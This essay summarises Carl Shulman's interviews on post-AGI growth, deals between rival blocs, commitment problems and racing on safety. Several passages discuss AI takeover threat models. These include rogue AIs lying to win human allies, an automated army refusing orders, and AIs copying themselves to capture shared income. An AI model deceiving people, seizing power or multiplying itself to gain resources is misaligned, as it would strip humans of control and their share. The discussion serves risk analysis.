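# Carl Shulman on bargaining, deals and conflict after AGI

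## The interviews and the economy Shulman expects

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher who studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change economies, governments and the balance of power between states. He studied philosophy at the University of Toronto and Harvard and law at New York University, and he blogs at Reflective Disequilibrium. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have written about the moral claims that digital minds might have on people. He also wrote *Racing to the precipice*, which models AI development as a race, with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong. In 2023 he was advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

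Much of Shulman's thinking concerns the period after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can do, including running companies and controlling robots. He thinks AGI could make everyone very rich, but could also let whoever leads in it dominate everyone else. He concludes that states and factions should make deals before anyone knows who will win.

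Shulman set out these views in four long interviews. Dwarkesh Patel released the first two on the Dwarkesh Podcast, his show about technology and history: *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) on 14 June and *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) on 26 June. A year later Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin and Harris (2024) published *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* on 27 June and *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* on 5 July. The economic forecast comes first because the case for deals depends on how much there will be to divide and how fast it will appear.

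### From AI research to robots

The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. Shulman expects AGI to cut that to well under a year, and the acceleration begins with AI doing AI research.

Shulman starts from the history of computer chips. He cited to Patel the paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which covers a period when computing power per dollar rose about a millionfold while the labour needed to keep it rising grew 18-fold. That is about twenty doublings of computing power per dollar and a little over four of labour, so each doubling of the workforce came with between four and five doublings of computing power per dollar. With human researchers this looks like diminishing returns, since every advance takes more people than the one before. If AI does the research, extra computing power means extra researchers, and their number grows much faster than the difficulty of the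 work.

Shulman expects software to improve before hardware does. Better software can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. In 2023 he estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every eight months, and suggested that each doubling might take 25 to 35 percent more effort than the last. For example, if AI did all the research, each doubling of efficiency doubled the AI workforce, and each doubling took 30 percent more effort, then each would take 0.65 times as long as the one before. The first would take eight months, the second about five, and the third a little over three. The doublings would stop when no better software was possible on the available chips, or sooner if some other input ran short.

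Patel doubted that AI assistants would matter much while a handful of exceptional people produce most of the breakthroughs. Shulman agreed that such bottlenecks exist, and said that the stronger they are, the more of the gain comes close to full AGI. But he thinks the acceleration can begin while AI still has weaknesses. An AI that raised researchers' effective output by 50 or 100 percent would shorten the next round of research, and the next AI would give a bigger boost.

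Shulman expects robots to follow because he thinks they mainly lack good control software. Until there are enough of them, people would do the physical work. A worker with a phone and a headset could do skilled construction under an AI's instructions. Car makers would convert their plants to build robots, as American industry converted to military production in the Second World War. Shulman estimates that an industry producing over 60 million cars a year could build a billion human-sized robots from a similar mass of machinery. That is about seventeen robots per car, or about 90 kilograms each if a car weighs 1.5 tonnes, so the estimate is reasonable by weight. It is less certain by cost because, as he acknowledged, high-end robots are worth more per kilogram than cars.

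Once robots can do the physical work, the human population no longer limits growth. Today an extra factory is worth little without extra workers to staff it. In the economy Shulman describes, factories and robots make more factories and robots, and their number doubles at a regular interval until there are no more metals, places to put solar panels, or room for waste heat.

### A million watts per person

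In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman estimated how far away that ceiling is from the energy the Earth receives, using the human brain and body as proof of what a given amount of power can run. The right-hand column shows his calculation redone for a population of eight billion.

| Step | Shulman's figure | Unrounded |
|--|--|--|
| Energy humanity uses now | about 10^13 watts | 1,250 watts per person |
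| Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | about 2 × 10^17 watts | 20,000 times present use |
| Capturing 5 to 10% of it | a million watts per person | 1.25 to 2.5 million watts |
| Human-brain equivalents, at 20 watts each | 50,000 per person | 62,500 to 125,000 |
| Human-scale robots, at 100 watts each | 10,000 per person | 12,500 to 25,000 |
| One AI worker for a year, at $100 an hour | close to $1 million | $876,000 (8,760 hours) |
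| Skilled mental labour per person per year | more than $50 billion | $54.8 billion at the low end |

The first two figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The million watts is rounded down from 1.25 million, and the million dollars is rounded up from $876,000. Multiplying 50,000 brains by $876,000 gives $43.8 billion, which is less than his "more than $50 billion". The claim holds with either the rounded $1 million per brain or the unrounded 1.25 million watts per person. These differences matter little to an argument about factors of thousands. More importantly, the brains and the robots are alternative uses of the same power, so a person's share could run 50,000 brains, 10,000 robots, or some mixture.

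He also assumes that computers will become as energy-efficient as brains. If they needed ten times the power, the total would fall to 5,000 brain equivalents per person. The $50 billion is what the labour would cost at today's wages, but nobody could sell it for that. Shulman expects the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time to collapse relative to the price of a piece of toast, so the sum measures how much work would get done and is a poor guide to what anyone's income would buy.

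Beyond the Earth he puts the available solar energy and capacity to shed heat at about two billion times as much again.

### Why the doublings could take months

The ceiling would matter less to politics if the economy took centuries to reach it. Shulman bases his argument for fast growth on how soon each kind of machine could generate enough value to cover the cost of replacing it.

The margin is widest for chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time of the interviews, cost around $30,000, and Shulman thinks it performs about as many operations per second as a human brain, though with less memory. If software let it do work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, less than two weeks. Rapid expansion would raise chip prices. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth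 about $100 billion. If customers had to pay for all of that plant and equipment in a single year, on top of what they already paid, prices would be roughly two and a half times as high, and an H100 would take about a month to earn back its price.

A payback in money differs from a physical doubling, however, and the $100 an hour would last only while skilled labour stayed scarce. Shulman made the first point himself when discussing robots with Patel. A factory that normally spreads its cost over ten years would have to recover it in one, which could multiply capital costs tenfold. He expects savings on labour, larger production runs and better designs to offset the increase, and estimates that the robot population would double within months. This is an engineering judgement that a reader could doubt even while accepting everything he says about chips.

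Energy production is harder to expand quickly. Studies find that the best solar cells already return the energy used to make them in less than a year, or about two-thirds of a year for some types in equatorial deserts. Building new panel factories quickly adds to the energy needed up front. Shulman points out that solar panels cost about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now. He expects roughly another tenfold improvement, from which he projects a doubling time of about a month. This assumes that the energy needed to make panels will fall along with their price, but the two may not fall at the same rate.

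Living things show that physics allows such speeds. Some cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, double in as little as 12 hours. Duckweed takes a couple of days, and fruit flies, which have small brains, can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, and that an economy full of chip factories is more complicated than a fly. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to limited food and the time needed for learning. Farmers with unlimited feed have bred chickens that reach enormous size in six weeks. A child needs years of learning, whereas a trained AI can be copied whole onto each new computer. His reply is stronger on skills than on supply chains, since no organism has to assemble thousands of specialised parts from suppliers around the world.

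### The economists' objection

Shulman says that most economists who have considered such forecasts reject them. Their usual benchmark for "explosive" growth is 30 percent a year, a threshold from the researcher Tom Davidson, and their main argument is a version of the Baumol effect. When one part of an economy becomes far more productive, its goods get cheap and its share of spending shrinks, while the parts that have not improved come to make up most of spending. Agriculture, for example, was once most of the economy and is now a small part of it. These economists therefore expect whatever AI cannot speed up to hold back the rest of the economy.

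Shulman told 80,000 Hours that many of the proposed bottlenecks implicitly contradict the premise of AGI. If companies still need human managers, marketers or entrepreneurs, then the AI can't do jobs that people can, so it isn't AGI. This reply is sound, but it relies partly on the definition of AGI, and it shifts the dispute to whether such an AI will exist.

His other reply holds even if some work can't be automated. In the worst case, people want all goods in fixed proportions, and 1 percent of workers make something that only humans can make. If everything else is automated and everyone moves into that work, total output can still rise a hundredfold before it stalls. If the human-only share is half the economy, output can only double. So a sceptic has to name a bottleneck that is large today, and Shulman doesn't think anyone has. He cited *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review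 by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that put numbers on the common objections. By his account, they had difficulty finding plausible values that ruled out explosive growth. He also noted that the Industrial Revolution produced a Baumol effect, and people are now vastly richer than they were before it.

Some people will prefer human service whatever machines can do, but Shulman thinks few would keep paying for it. Among people with similar incomes, an hour of childcare costs about what a parent earns in an hour, and most parents would not spend their days minding a stranger's children to pay for a nanny who is worse than a robot. He takes more seriously the limit set by processes that cannot be hurried, such as some experiments or a crystal that may need a fixed number of days to grow. He had found none that would stop fast growth, and he invited others to propose one. Economists were still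 working on what would stay scarce after AGI in June 2026, when Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed it on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, 2026).

Wiblin also asked why, if all this is coming, growth has been flat or falling for fifty years. Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a small portion of the economy's tasks. Historically, doubling the world's computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. As AI takes on more kinds of work, he expects each doubling of computing power to bring a full doubling of revenue or more. His forecast can therefore be tested against the industry's revenue earlier than against national growth figures. Ordinary growth in the years before broad automation fits his account about as well as it fits the sceptics'.

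Governments might choose to slow economic growth. Shulman has "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at the maximum possible speed, and he can imagine the economy doubling every year instead of every month. But a country that held back alone would fall behind the others, so a real slowdown would require an agreement among the great powers.

### How confident he is

Wiblin asked in 2024 how likely it was that a transition of this broad kind would happen, or clearly begin, within 20 years. Shulman said it was "more likely than not". He was less sure how it would unfold, especially whether better software alone could drive the early acceleration or whether that would also require many more chips.

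He called an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, a serious risk but "not my median outcome". The year before, he had told Patel that the chance of a forcible takeover was "one in four or one in five", depending on the day. His estimate had been perhaps 10 percent in the 2000s, when he expected decades more to prepare. The newer estimate covers AI overthrowing the world's governments by force or trickery, but not futures in which people willingly share power with AI. It is a considered guess, not calculated from a model.

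An AI takeover might not interrupt the growth, since the AI systems in control might build the same industries for their own ends. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that AI would become able to threaten human control, or to undermine nuclear deterrence, at about the point when it could automate its own improvement, and that having two years rather than two months to work on making it safe could matter enormously. Ownership of an economy thousands of times larger than today's would be decided in the same period. Would the prospect of so much wealth make the parties less likely to fight over it?

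## What each side gains from a deal

Shulman thinks the parties have good reasons to agree, starting with their security. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows who will win an AI race, and that each bloc (a state, or a group of allied states that bargains as one party) would probably dislike being militarily helpless more than it would like its rivals to be helpless. No state gains from an AI takeover, and a race makes one more likely because governments that fear being overtaken accept risks they would otherwise refuse. So he sees "a lot of room for deals" that every party would expect to benefit from.

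Those reasons would hold even if the economy barely grew, but abundance adds another. Most goods have diminishing returns, so each additional unit of wealth matters less to its owner than the one before. A bloc sure of becoming hundreds of times richer therefore has less to gain by fighting for the rest.

### Two blocs and a thousand units

Diminishing returns to wealth could leave a lot of room for a deal, as an invented example (not Shulman's) illustrates. Two blocs each have wealth of 1 today and are racing for a total of 1,000. The winner gets 999 and the loser keeps 1. Suppose both have logarithmic utility, a common model of diminishing returns in which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. A bloc with 500 would then gain about one doubling by taking everything, and lose about nine by falling to 1.

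A bloc with probability p of winning values the race as much as a guaranteed 999^p. At even odds that is the square root of 999, or about 32, so each bloc would accept a guaranteed share of about 3 percent of the total instead of racing. The bargaining range, made up of the splits both blocs prefer to racing, runs from 32–968 to 968–32. If one bloc has a 95 percent chance of winning, it needs at least about 707 and the other would accept as little as about 1.4, which still leaves a wide range. The stronger bloc would accept an equal split until its chance of winning passed 90 percent.

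With linear utility, the last unit is worth as much as the first. If each bloc has an even chance of winning the race, each will therefore accept no less than 500, which leaves nothing to bargain over. But if racing also carries a 20 percent risk that both get nothing, each will accept as little as 400, and a deal can divide the remaining 200.

| Utility and odds | Least the first bloc accepts | Least the second bloc accepts | Left to bargain over |
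|--|--|--|--|
| Both logarithmic, 50:50 | 32 | 32 | 937 |
| Both logarithmic, 95:5 | 707 | 1.4 | 291 |
| Both linear, 50:50 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Both linear, 50:50, with a 20% risk that both get nothing | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| First linear, second logarithmic, 50:50 | 500 | 32 | 468 |

The last row matters because rivals may value wealth differently. A bloc that always wants more wealth can still make a deal with one that mainly wants security.

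The shared risk makes a deal possible only if leaders believe the risk is real. Shulman told Patel that experiments which caught an AI planning a takeover would give each government more reason to cooperate and more reason to expect its rival to cooperate too. He also warned that once safety work had cut the apparent risk to 1 percent or less, people would round it down to zero and go ahead.

### The case for settling early

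Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a similar calculation in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) to argue for advance deals, which the parties make before they know who will end up ahead. It compares these deals to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from agreeing a policy before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards they have nothing to trade.

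In one example, the United States and China compete for 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and both have logarithmic utility. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of competing. The remaining 9,800 units, or 98 percent of the total, are the gains from trade, meaning what the parties get beyond the minimum each would accept. If one side's chance of winning is 90 percent, the gains fall to 60 percent of the total. At 95 percent they are 37 percent, and at 99 percent only 9 percent.

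Forethought concludes that waiting reduces the gains from a deal on average, whatever the odds are now. If both sides' estimate of the odds is unbiased, they can't predict which way it will move. A move towards certainty reduces the gains by more than an equal move towards even odds increases them. This doesn't guarantee an early deal, since a leader may still prefer to hold out.

People can also gain from a deal when they are uncertain about the size of the economy, even if they aren't competing. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if resources turn out to be plentiful and 10 if they don't, with equal probability. Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units in the good case and she will give him 8 in the bad one. Annie's expected wealth rises from 55 to 66. Bob's expected wealth falls, but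 he takes less risk. He values his prospects under the deal as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, compared with 31.6 without it.

A serious objection to early deals is that people may sign away resources before they understand what those resources are worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10 percent of their eventual claim, and cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. The objection is strongest for private citizens, who could wait. Rival blocs may not be able to wait, because a race would also settle who owns what before anyone had time to reflect.

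Another reason Forethought wants the great powers to share is that people could compare two political systems and move from one to the other, while a single ruler could impose one set of values on everyone. Forethought is less sure that the powers could enforce such a deal, but it is more hopeful than not.

### How small a share would be enough

Shulman thinks people within a country would gain a great deal if their government kept redistributing at today's rates. Governments already redistribute a noticeable share of output, and some spend about half of it. He told 80,000 Hours that if total wealth rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and those shares stayed the same, people would on average be hundreds of times richer than today. Gains that large would require growth near the top of that range. If a government handed out 30 percent of output equally, each person would receive 30 times today's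 average income after a hundredfold rise, and 300 times after a thousandfold rise.

Shulman's host, Wiblin, suggested that redistributing 1 percent of world output might let everyone live in luxury. That also depends on how much output grows. After thousandfold growth, 1 percent would give each person ten times today's average income, but after hundredfold growth it would give them only today's average.

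Shulman also expects redistribution to become less costly. Heavy taxes on wages and investment discourage work and investment, but once natural resources are what limits industry, a government can auction the right to use them without shrinking output much. He imagines someone who could earn $500,000 a year in wages or receive $100 million a year from resource revenue, and thinks voters in a democracy would find the choice easy. A dictator could keep the money, as the elites of some oil states do now. Even then, Shulman thinks letting people leave for richer and freer countries would be a cheap compromise.

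Countries start from very unequal positions. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. But most of the sunlight reaching Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, largely outside any state's territory, and no state owns space. Shulman suggests that states could divide the right to release heat by population, past economic contribution, or a mix of the two, and that each could get a share of space. Such a deal would be easier than most because nobody would have to give up anything they already use.

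Smaller countries also have something to offer. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American export controls depend on Dutch cooperation. Shulman thinks the Dutch should ask now for assurances in return, perhaps in a treaty, that the United States won't use a lead in AI to claim the oceans and space for itself.

The most distant resources should be the easiest to share. Nobody at home could consume anything from a sufficiently remote galaxy, because the universe would expand too much during the trip there for anyone to return. Shulman expects weaker concerns to decide what happens there, such as beauty, the environment, wanting many descendants, or wanting to make the world better from an impartial point of view. He points out that people vote to pay far more in tax than they give to charity, so the decision might be largely political.

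Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, describes what such a bargain might look like. Most people want a good life by ordinary standards, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted.

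The essay is less confident that wealth will make people generous. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This is weak evidence about how people millions of times richer would behave. Low giving also weakens the case for deals less than it might seem, because 6 percent of a vastly larger economy would still be a lot of money, and a bargain requires only that each side prefer its share to a fight.

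### Rank, ambition and threats

Growth can provide more houses and medicine, but only one bloc can rank first. If two rival armies both become a thousand times stronger, neither country is safer. A bloc that cares mainly about rank therefore gains little from abundance. Shulman's claim about helplessness still applies, because a bloc that fears coming last more than it wants to come first would prefer parity to an even chance of either. The bargaining range disappears only if both blocs care about almost nothing except coming first.

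Some people's wants grow with their wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the examples of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who collects galaxies or wants ever more shrines to himself. An ideology can be just as hard to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that as people get richer and meet their other needs, most of the new resources will go to the wants that are hardest to satisfy. This weakens the argument from abundance, because growth gives the most weight to the preferences that make compromise difficult.

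Suppose that each bloc in the two-bloc example values wealth by its square, so that 1,000 units are worth four times as much as 500. At even odds each would demand about 706 units, so no division of 1,000 could satisfy both. An equal split would appeal to them only if the risk of both getting nothing reached about 50 percent. Parties with such values can reach a deal mainly when they want different things, as in the bargain over galaxies.

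Threats can make a deal attractive by making the alternative worse. In his interview with Patel, Shulman described an AI that develops a slow-acting biological weapon and its countermeasure, releases the weapon, and then protects only those who surrender. Surrender might be the victims' best remaining choice, but they would be far worse off than before the threat. Likewise, a bloc that could credibly threaten to leave its rival with 1 unit could make it accept little more than 1, even if it would have demanded 32 without the threat. Both blocs would then have reason to spend resources on making and resisting threats. A party that cares intensely about preventing suffering would be especially vulnerable, since its rival might be able to create suffering using few resources. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's account, the prospects for trade between moral views therefore depend partly on threats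 and on how heavily bad outcomes weigh against good ones.

### Sharing with AIs

If AIs have desires of their own, they too may have claims on whatever is being divided. In their paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, as Shulman described it to 80,000 Hours, he and Bostrom propose that nobody should force AIs to work, or create AIs that wish they had never existed. They also think that people would need some lasting favouritism, because the resources that keep one human alive could run many AIs.

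For example, suppose that a government taxes natural resources and pays an equal basic income to every human and every AI. Any AI that spends its income on copies of itself adds new recipients, who can do the same. AIs that copy themselves soon outnumber those that don't, and the payment falls until it barely supports the qualifying AI that needs the least power. Shulman thinks the Earth could supply a million watts per person. With eight billion people and AIs that run on 20 watts each, there could be about 400 trillion AIs by the time the payment fell to 20 watts, a fifth of what a human body uses. Starting from one AI per person, the AIs would reach that number in about 16 doublings, which would take less than a day if each AI could copy itself in an hour.

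Shulman's remedy is to give existing people pensions or endowments that no later government can tax away. He told Patel that a law could also require anyone who creates a child or an AI to give it a minimum amount of wealth. People who wanted many descendants would then divide their own resources among them instead of drawing on everyone else's. Such a law has a moral drawback, since it would prevent the creation of some minds that would have had good lives.

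The AIs would give up little by agreeing to a deal. When Shulman imagined what rogue AIs might say to win human allies, one of their arguments was that treating people well "wouldn't be that costly". He added that people would find it hard to know whether such a promise was true. Even if treating people well took few resources, an AI would still need a reason to do it. An AI that was certain to win wouldn't need to offer anything, and people's survival would depend on whether it cared about them or about keeping its word.

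For this reason Shulman is interested in what Patel called partial alignment. An AI might want a somewhat different future than people do, but be so averse to lying, for example, that it won't do what a takeover would require. Developers can train such prohibitions more easily than good overall goals, because they can check whether an AI lied much sooner than whether it made the world better. Even imperfect prohibitions, if they rule out enough ways to seize power, let people get more useful work from the AI, including work on making its successors safe.

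Patel compared this to the way most people don't kill a boss they dislike. Shulman thought the comparison left out why human morality works. People have roughly similar physical strength, everyone else outnumbers any one person, and even a dictator needs supporters. Over many generations, groups also punished or killed their most violent members. Unlike a human criminal, an AI might use the proceeds of a crime to make a million copies of itself. Moral rules that keep the peace among people of similar strength may therefore fail with AIs that could defeat humans by acting together.

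A fair bargain also requires that the AIs' agreement be their own. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a company could build an AI that returned every dollar it received and voted as the company wished. Giving that AI property and a vote would only make the company more powerful. An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily be good for AIs in general, either. The AIs in charge might create others that suffer whenever they fail at a task, if that made the new AIs more useful.

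If there is no takeover, Shulman expects human institutions to approve the path civilisation takes. In that case he also expects much of today's human diversity to survive, at least in the solar system or the galaxy, even if people agree to fill more distant regions with one thing they consider very good. For that diversity to last, he told Patel, societies would have to rule out irreversible outcomes. A democracy with a one-in-fifty chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship at each election would have only a 36 percent chance of surviving fifty elections.

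Fast AIs would make such dangers urgent. If their societies thought a million times faster than people and had a major war once every thousand years of subjective time, the wars would be less than nine hours apart. Shulman finds some hope in this, because governments neglect disasters that may be a century off but would have a strong reason to sign a lasting ban on wars of mass destruction if the alternative might be a war this year.

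## Why a leader might seize power instead of sharing it

Because of diminishing returns, two blocs have good reason to share while either could lose. A bloc that is nearly certain to win has much less need of a deal. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a bloc could reach that position by disarming its rival or by outgrowing it. Either would be an extreme first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting military or economic benefit from being first to deploy a technology.

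### Disarming a rival

Shulman compares the military danger to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq lost far more people than the American-led coalition did. His rough estimate of the casualty ratio was about 100 to 1 when he spoke to Patel and "hundreds or 1,000 to 1" a year later. He attributes much of the difference to guided weapons that reliably hit their targets, and thinks a technological lead of only a few decades can have such effects.

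AGI could open a gap of that size quickly. Even if the world slowed progress to a decade's worth per year, a bloc two years behind would have weapons effectively twenty years out of date. It would also have far fewer weapons than the leader, because the leader's factories would have been multiplying in the meantime.

Today a weaker state with nuclear weapons can deter a stronger one by threatening to retaliate. Shulman thinks a leader could end that protection by building many defensive weapons for every missile its rival has, and by disabling the rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Against a bloc one or two years behind, he said, "it might be no contest". The leader might disarm its rival without heavy casualties on either side, and Wiblin pointed out that this would lessen its moral qualms about doing so.

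The Gulf War is weak evidence about nuclear deterrence, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed rival, a leader would have to stop almost every warhead and could never fully test its defences beforehand. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China today, but it won't risk losing a major city to do so.

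Patel also objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted a far better-equipped American army. Shulman replied that in both wars the United States could destroy any fixed position but couldn't suppress an insurgency within its legal and ethical limits. He expects AI to be very good at suppressing insurgencies, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. A leader that refused to use such surveillance would still struggle to govern a conquered country, but it might not need to conquer one.

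### Outgrowing a rival

A leading bloc could come to dominate others without attacking anyone. If its robots and factories doubled 12 times in a year, it would end the year with 4,096 times as many. Shulman imagines that, unless space law stopped it, the leader would send them to the oceans, the Moon and the asteroids, which no state owns. A rival that acquired the same technology a year later could remove them only by force, and would be far too weak to do so.

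The gap could therefore outlast the technological lead. Suppose both blocs start with the same amount of industry and double it every month, but the follower starts a year late. Once both are growing, the leader stays 4,096 times as large, and when they have used up everything within reach, the follower holds about 0.02 percent of it. Late starters can usually catch up once a leader's growth slows, but here the leader slows down only because nothing is left to claim. Shulman concludes that a state's power would depend much less on the size and skills of its population and much more on its access to natural resources.

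The result depends heavily on the doubling time. A year's lead would multiply industry by 16 if it doubled every three months, but by only 4 if it doubled every six months, and the follower could then end up with about a fifth of the total. So Shulman's case for a permanent gap relies on his forecast of very fast robot production.

### Promises a leader could later break

A bloc that expects to pull ahead could promise its rival a comfortable share, but the rival may not be able to rely on the promise. The political scientists Fearon (1995) and Powell (2006) explain why this can lead to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* and *War as a Commitment Problem*. Neither paper is on the reading list that 80,000 Hours published with Shulman's first interview, but their reasoning applies directly to the leads he describes.

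Fearon argues that because war is costly, both sides would do better to agree on a result similar to what the war would decide and avoid the fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has secrets and a reason to bluff. Before their war of 1904, Russia thought it would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan couldn't prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. AI may create similar disagreements, because satellites can show how many data centres a country has but not how capable its AI is.

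The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one party will later have both the ability and a reason to break its promise. In Fearon's account, a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

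The example of two blocs racing for 1,000 units shows how strong the incentive can be. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, contesting the prize now is worth as much to each bloc as a guaranteed 32 units. If one bloc learns that its chance of winning will soon fall from 50 percent to 5 percent, the later leader would need to offer it only 999^0.05, or about 1.4 units. That bloc therefore gains by acting early unless conflict would destroy more than 95 percent of what the winner and the loser would each otherwise have.

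Powell's model gives a lower threshold because it assumes linear utility and lets the declining bloc keep whatever peace saves. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, fighting now is worth 0.5(1 − *d*) of the total to the declining bloc. If it waits, it must concede 0.95(1 − *d*), the amount its rival could then win by fighting, and it keeps the other 0.05 + 0.95*d*. Fighting now is better if *d* is less than about 31 percent. In general, a bloc that cares enough about the long run will fight when the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the fraction a war would destroy.

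The size of the prize doesn't appear in Powell's condition, so making everyone richer doesn't affect whether the condition holds. But with logarithmic utility, a larger prize makes the problem worse. If the blocs were competing for a million units, contesting now would be worth about 1,000 units to the weaker bloc, and waiting would be worth about 2. To deter that bloc, conflict would have to destroy 99.8 percent of what it would end up with, whether it won or lost.

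The future leader also can't pay in advance. It has only 1 unit today, and handing over all of it would leave the rival with 2, far short of 32. Today's wealth can buy less when the economy is about to grow faster.

The leader would still lose little by keeping the promise. Giving up 32 units instead of 1.4 would reduce its wealth by about 3 percent, which matters to it less than a twentieth as much as doubling its wealth would. Even a weak wish to be honest, or to avoid a dispute at home, could outweigh that loss. But the weaker bloc would be betting its future on the leader having such a wish, and on every later government sharing it.

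States often keep agreements because they will have to deal with each other again. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to show why that may fail. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A promise of future cooperation can't restrain them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Other countries can't easily enforce a deal between states either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that other countries can now punish a state for breaking a treaty by cutting trade or military ties, but could not restrain one with overwhelming superiority. The post gives a more than 50 percent chance, based on judgement rather than a model, that a country would gain such superiority if it alone developed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

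The oceans and space are also hard to divide because their resources are a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A bloc that accepted a small share of space might likewise become too weak to defend even that share. In Fearon's analysis, a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving its rival some of the sources of its new strength, so a share of robots and energy would reassure a rival more than a promise of income.

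### Power grabs within a country

Citizens face a similar commitment problem with their own rulers. A ruler today needs soldiers to obey, workers to turn up and people to pay taxes. If AI and robots did all the work and the fighting, the ruler would no longer need any of these people, and would lose a practical reason to share wealth with them or respect their rights. A power grab, in which one faction, company, state or AI system seizes control without the consent of the others, would then need far fewer accomplices.

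The change could happen within a single election cycle. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that holding elections every four or five years during such fast growth would be like holding a single election for the whole Industrial Revolution, with a British prime minister from 1800 still in office today. Voters could elect a government that depended on them, and it could stop depending on them before the next election. The generous redistribution Shulman expects in a democracy therefore requires the democracy to survive that period.

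Katzke and Futerman think a race to build superintelligence makes this worse. The few people who controlled a superintelligence could overpower their own country as well as its rivals, so a coup would be much more likely to succeed. A race also encourages governments to build the system quickly and in secret, which leaves legislators and the public little time to set limits. They conclude that an American project meant to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States.

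Domestic rivalry can also make foreign conflict more likely. In Powell's analysis, a faction may start a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in power. A settlement might leave the whole country richer, but the faction can't trust its domestic opponents to give it a fair share once they take over.

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines no longer needs human consent but depends on the machines instead. Shulman described to Patel a government that builds a largely automated army, gives it an order, and finds that it doesn't obey. By then people could do nothing to stop the army, and the ruler would lose power to the AI.

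### How racing affects safety

Rivals can do great damage even if none of them plans to seize power, because each may neglect safety to avoid coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI first. If its safety level is 0.7, for example, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

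The other main factor is enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each team lowers its safety until the better chance of winning no longer justifies the added danger. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, teams stop at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *μ* is the range of possible skill, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams.

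The table applies the paper's formulas to the case where *μ* is 1, so dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
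| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model. More teams usually raise it, although adding teams can help in some cases where skill matters more and each team knows only its own skill. Surprisingly, information can also increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. When everyone's skill is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to the same maximum.

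These percentages come from a very simple model and aren't forecasts. But the model shows that a credible promise to share would help even if the race went ahead, because a team that expected to do well if a rival won would have less reason to cut its own precautions.

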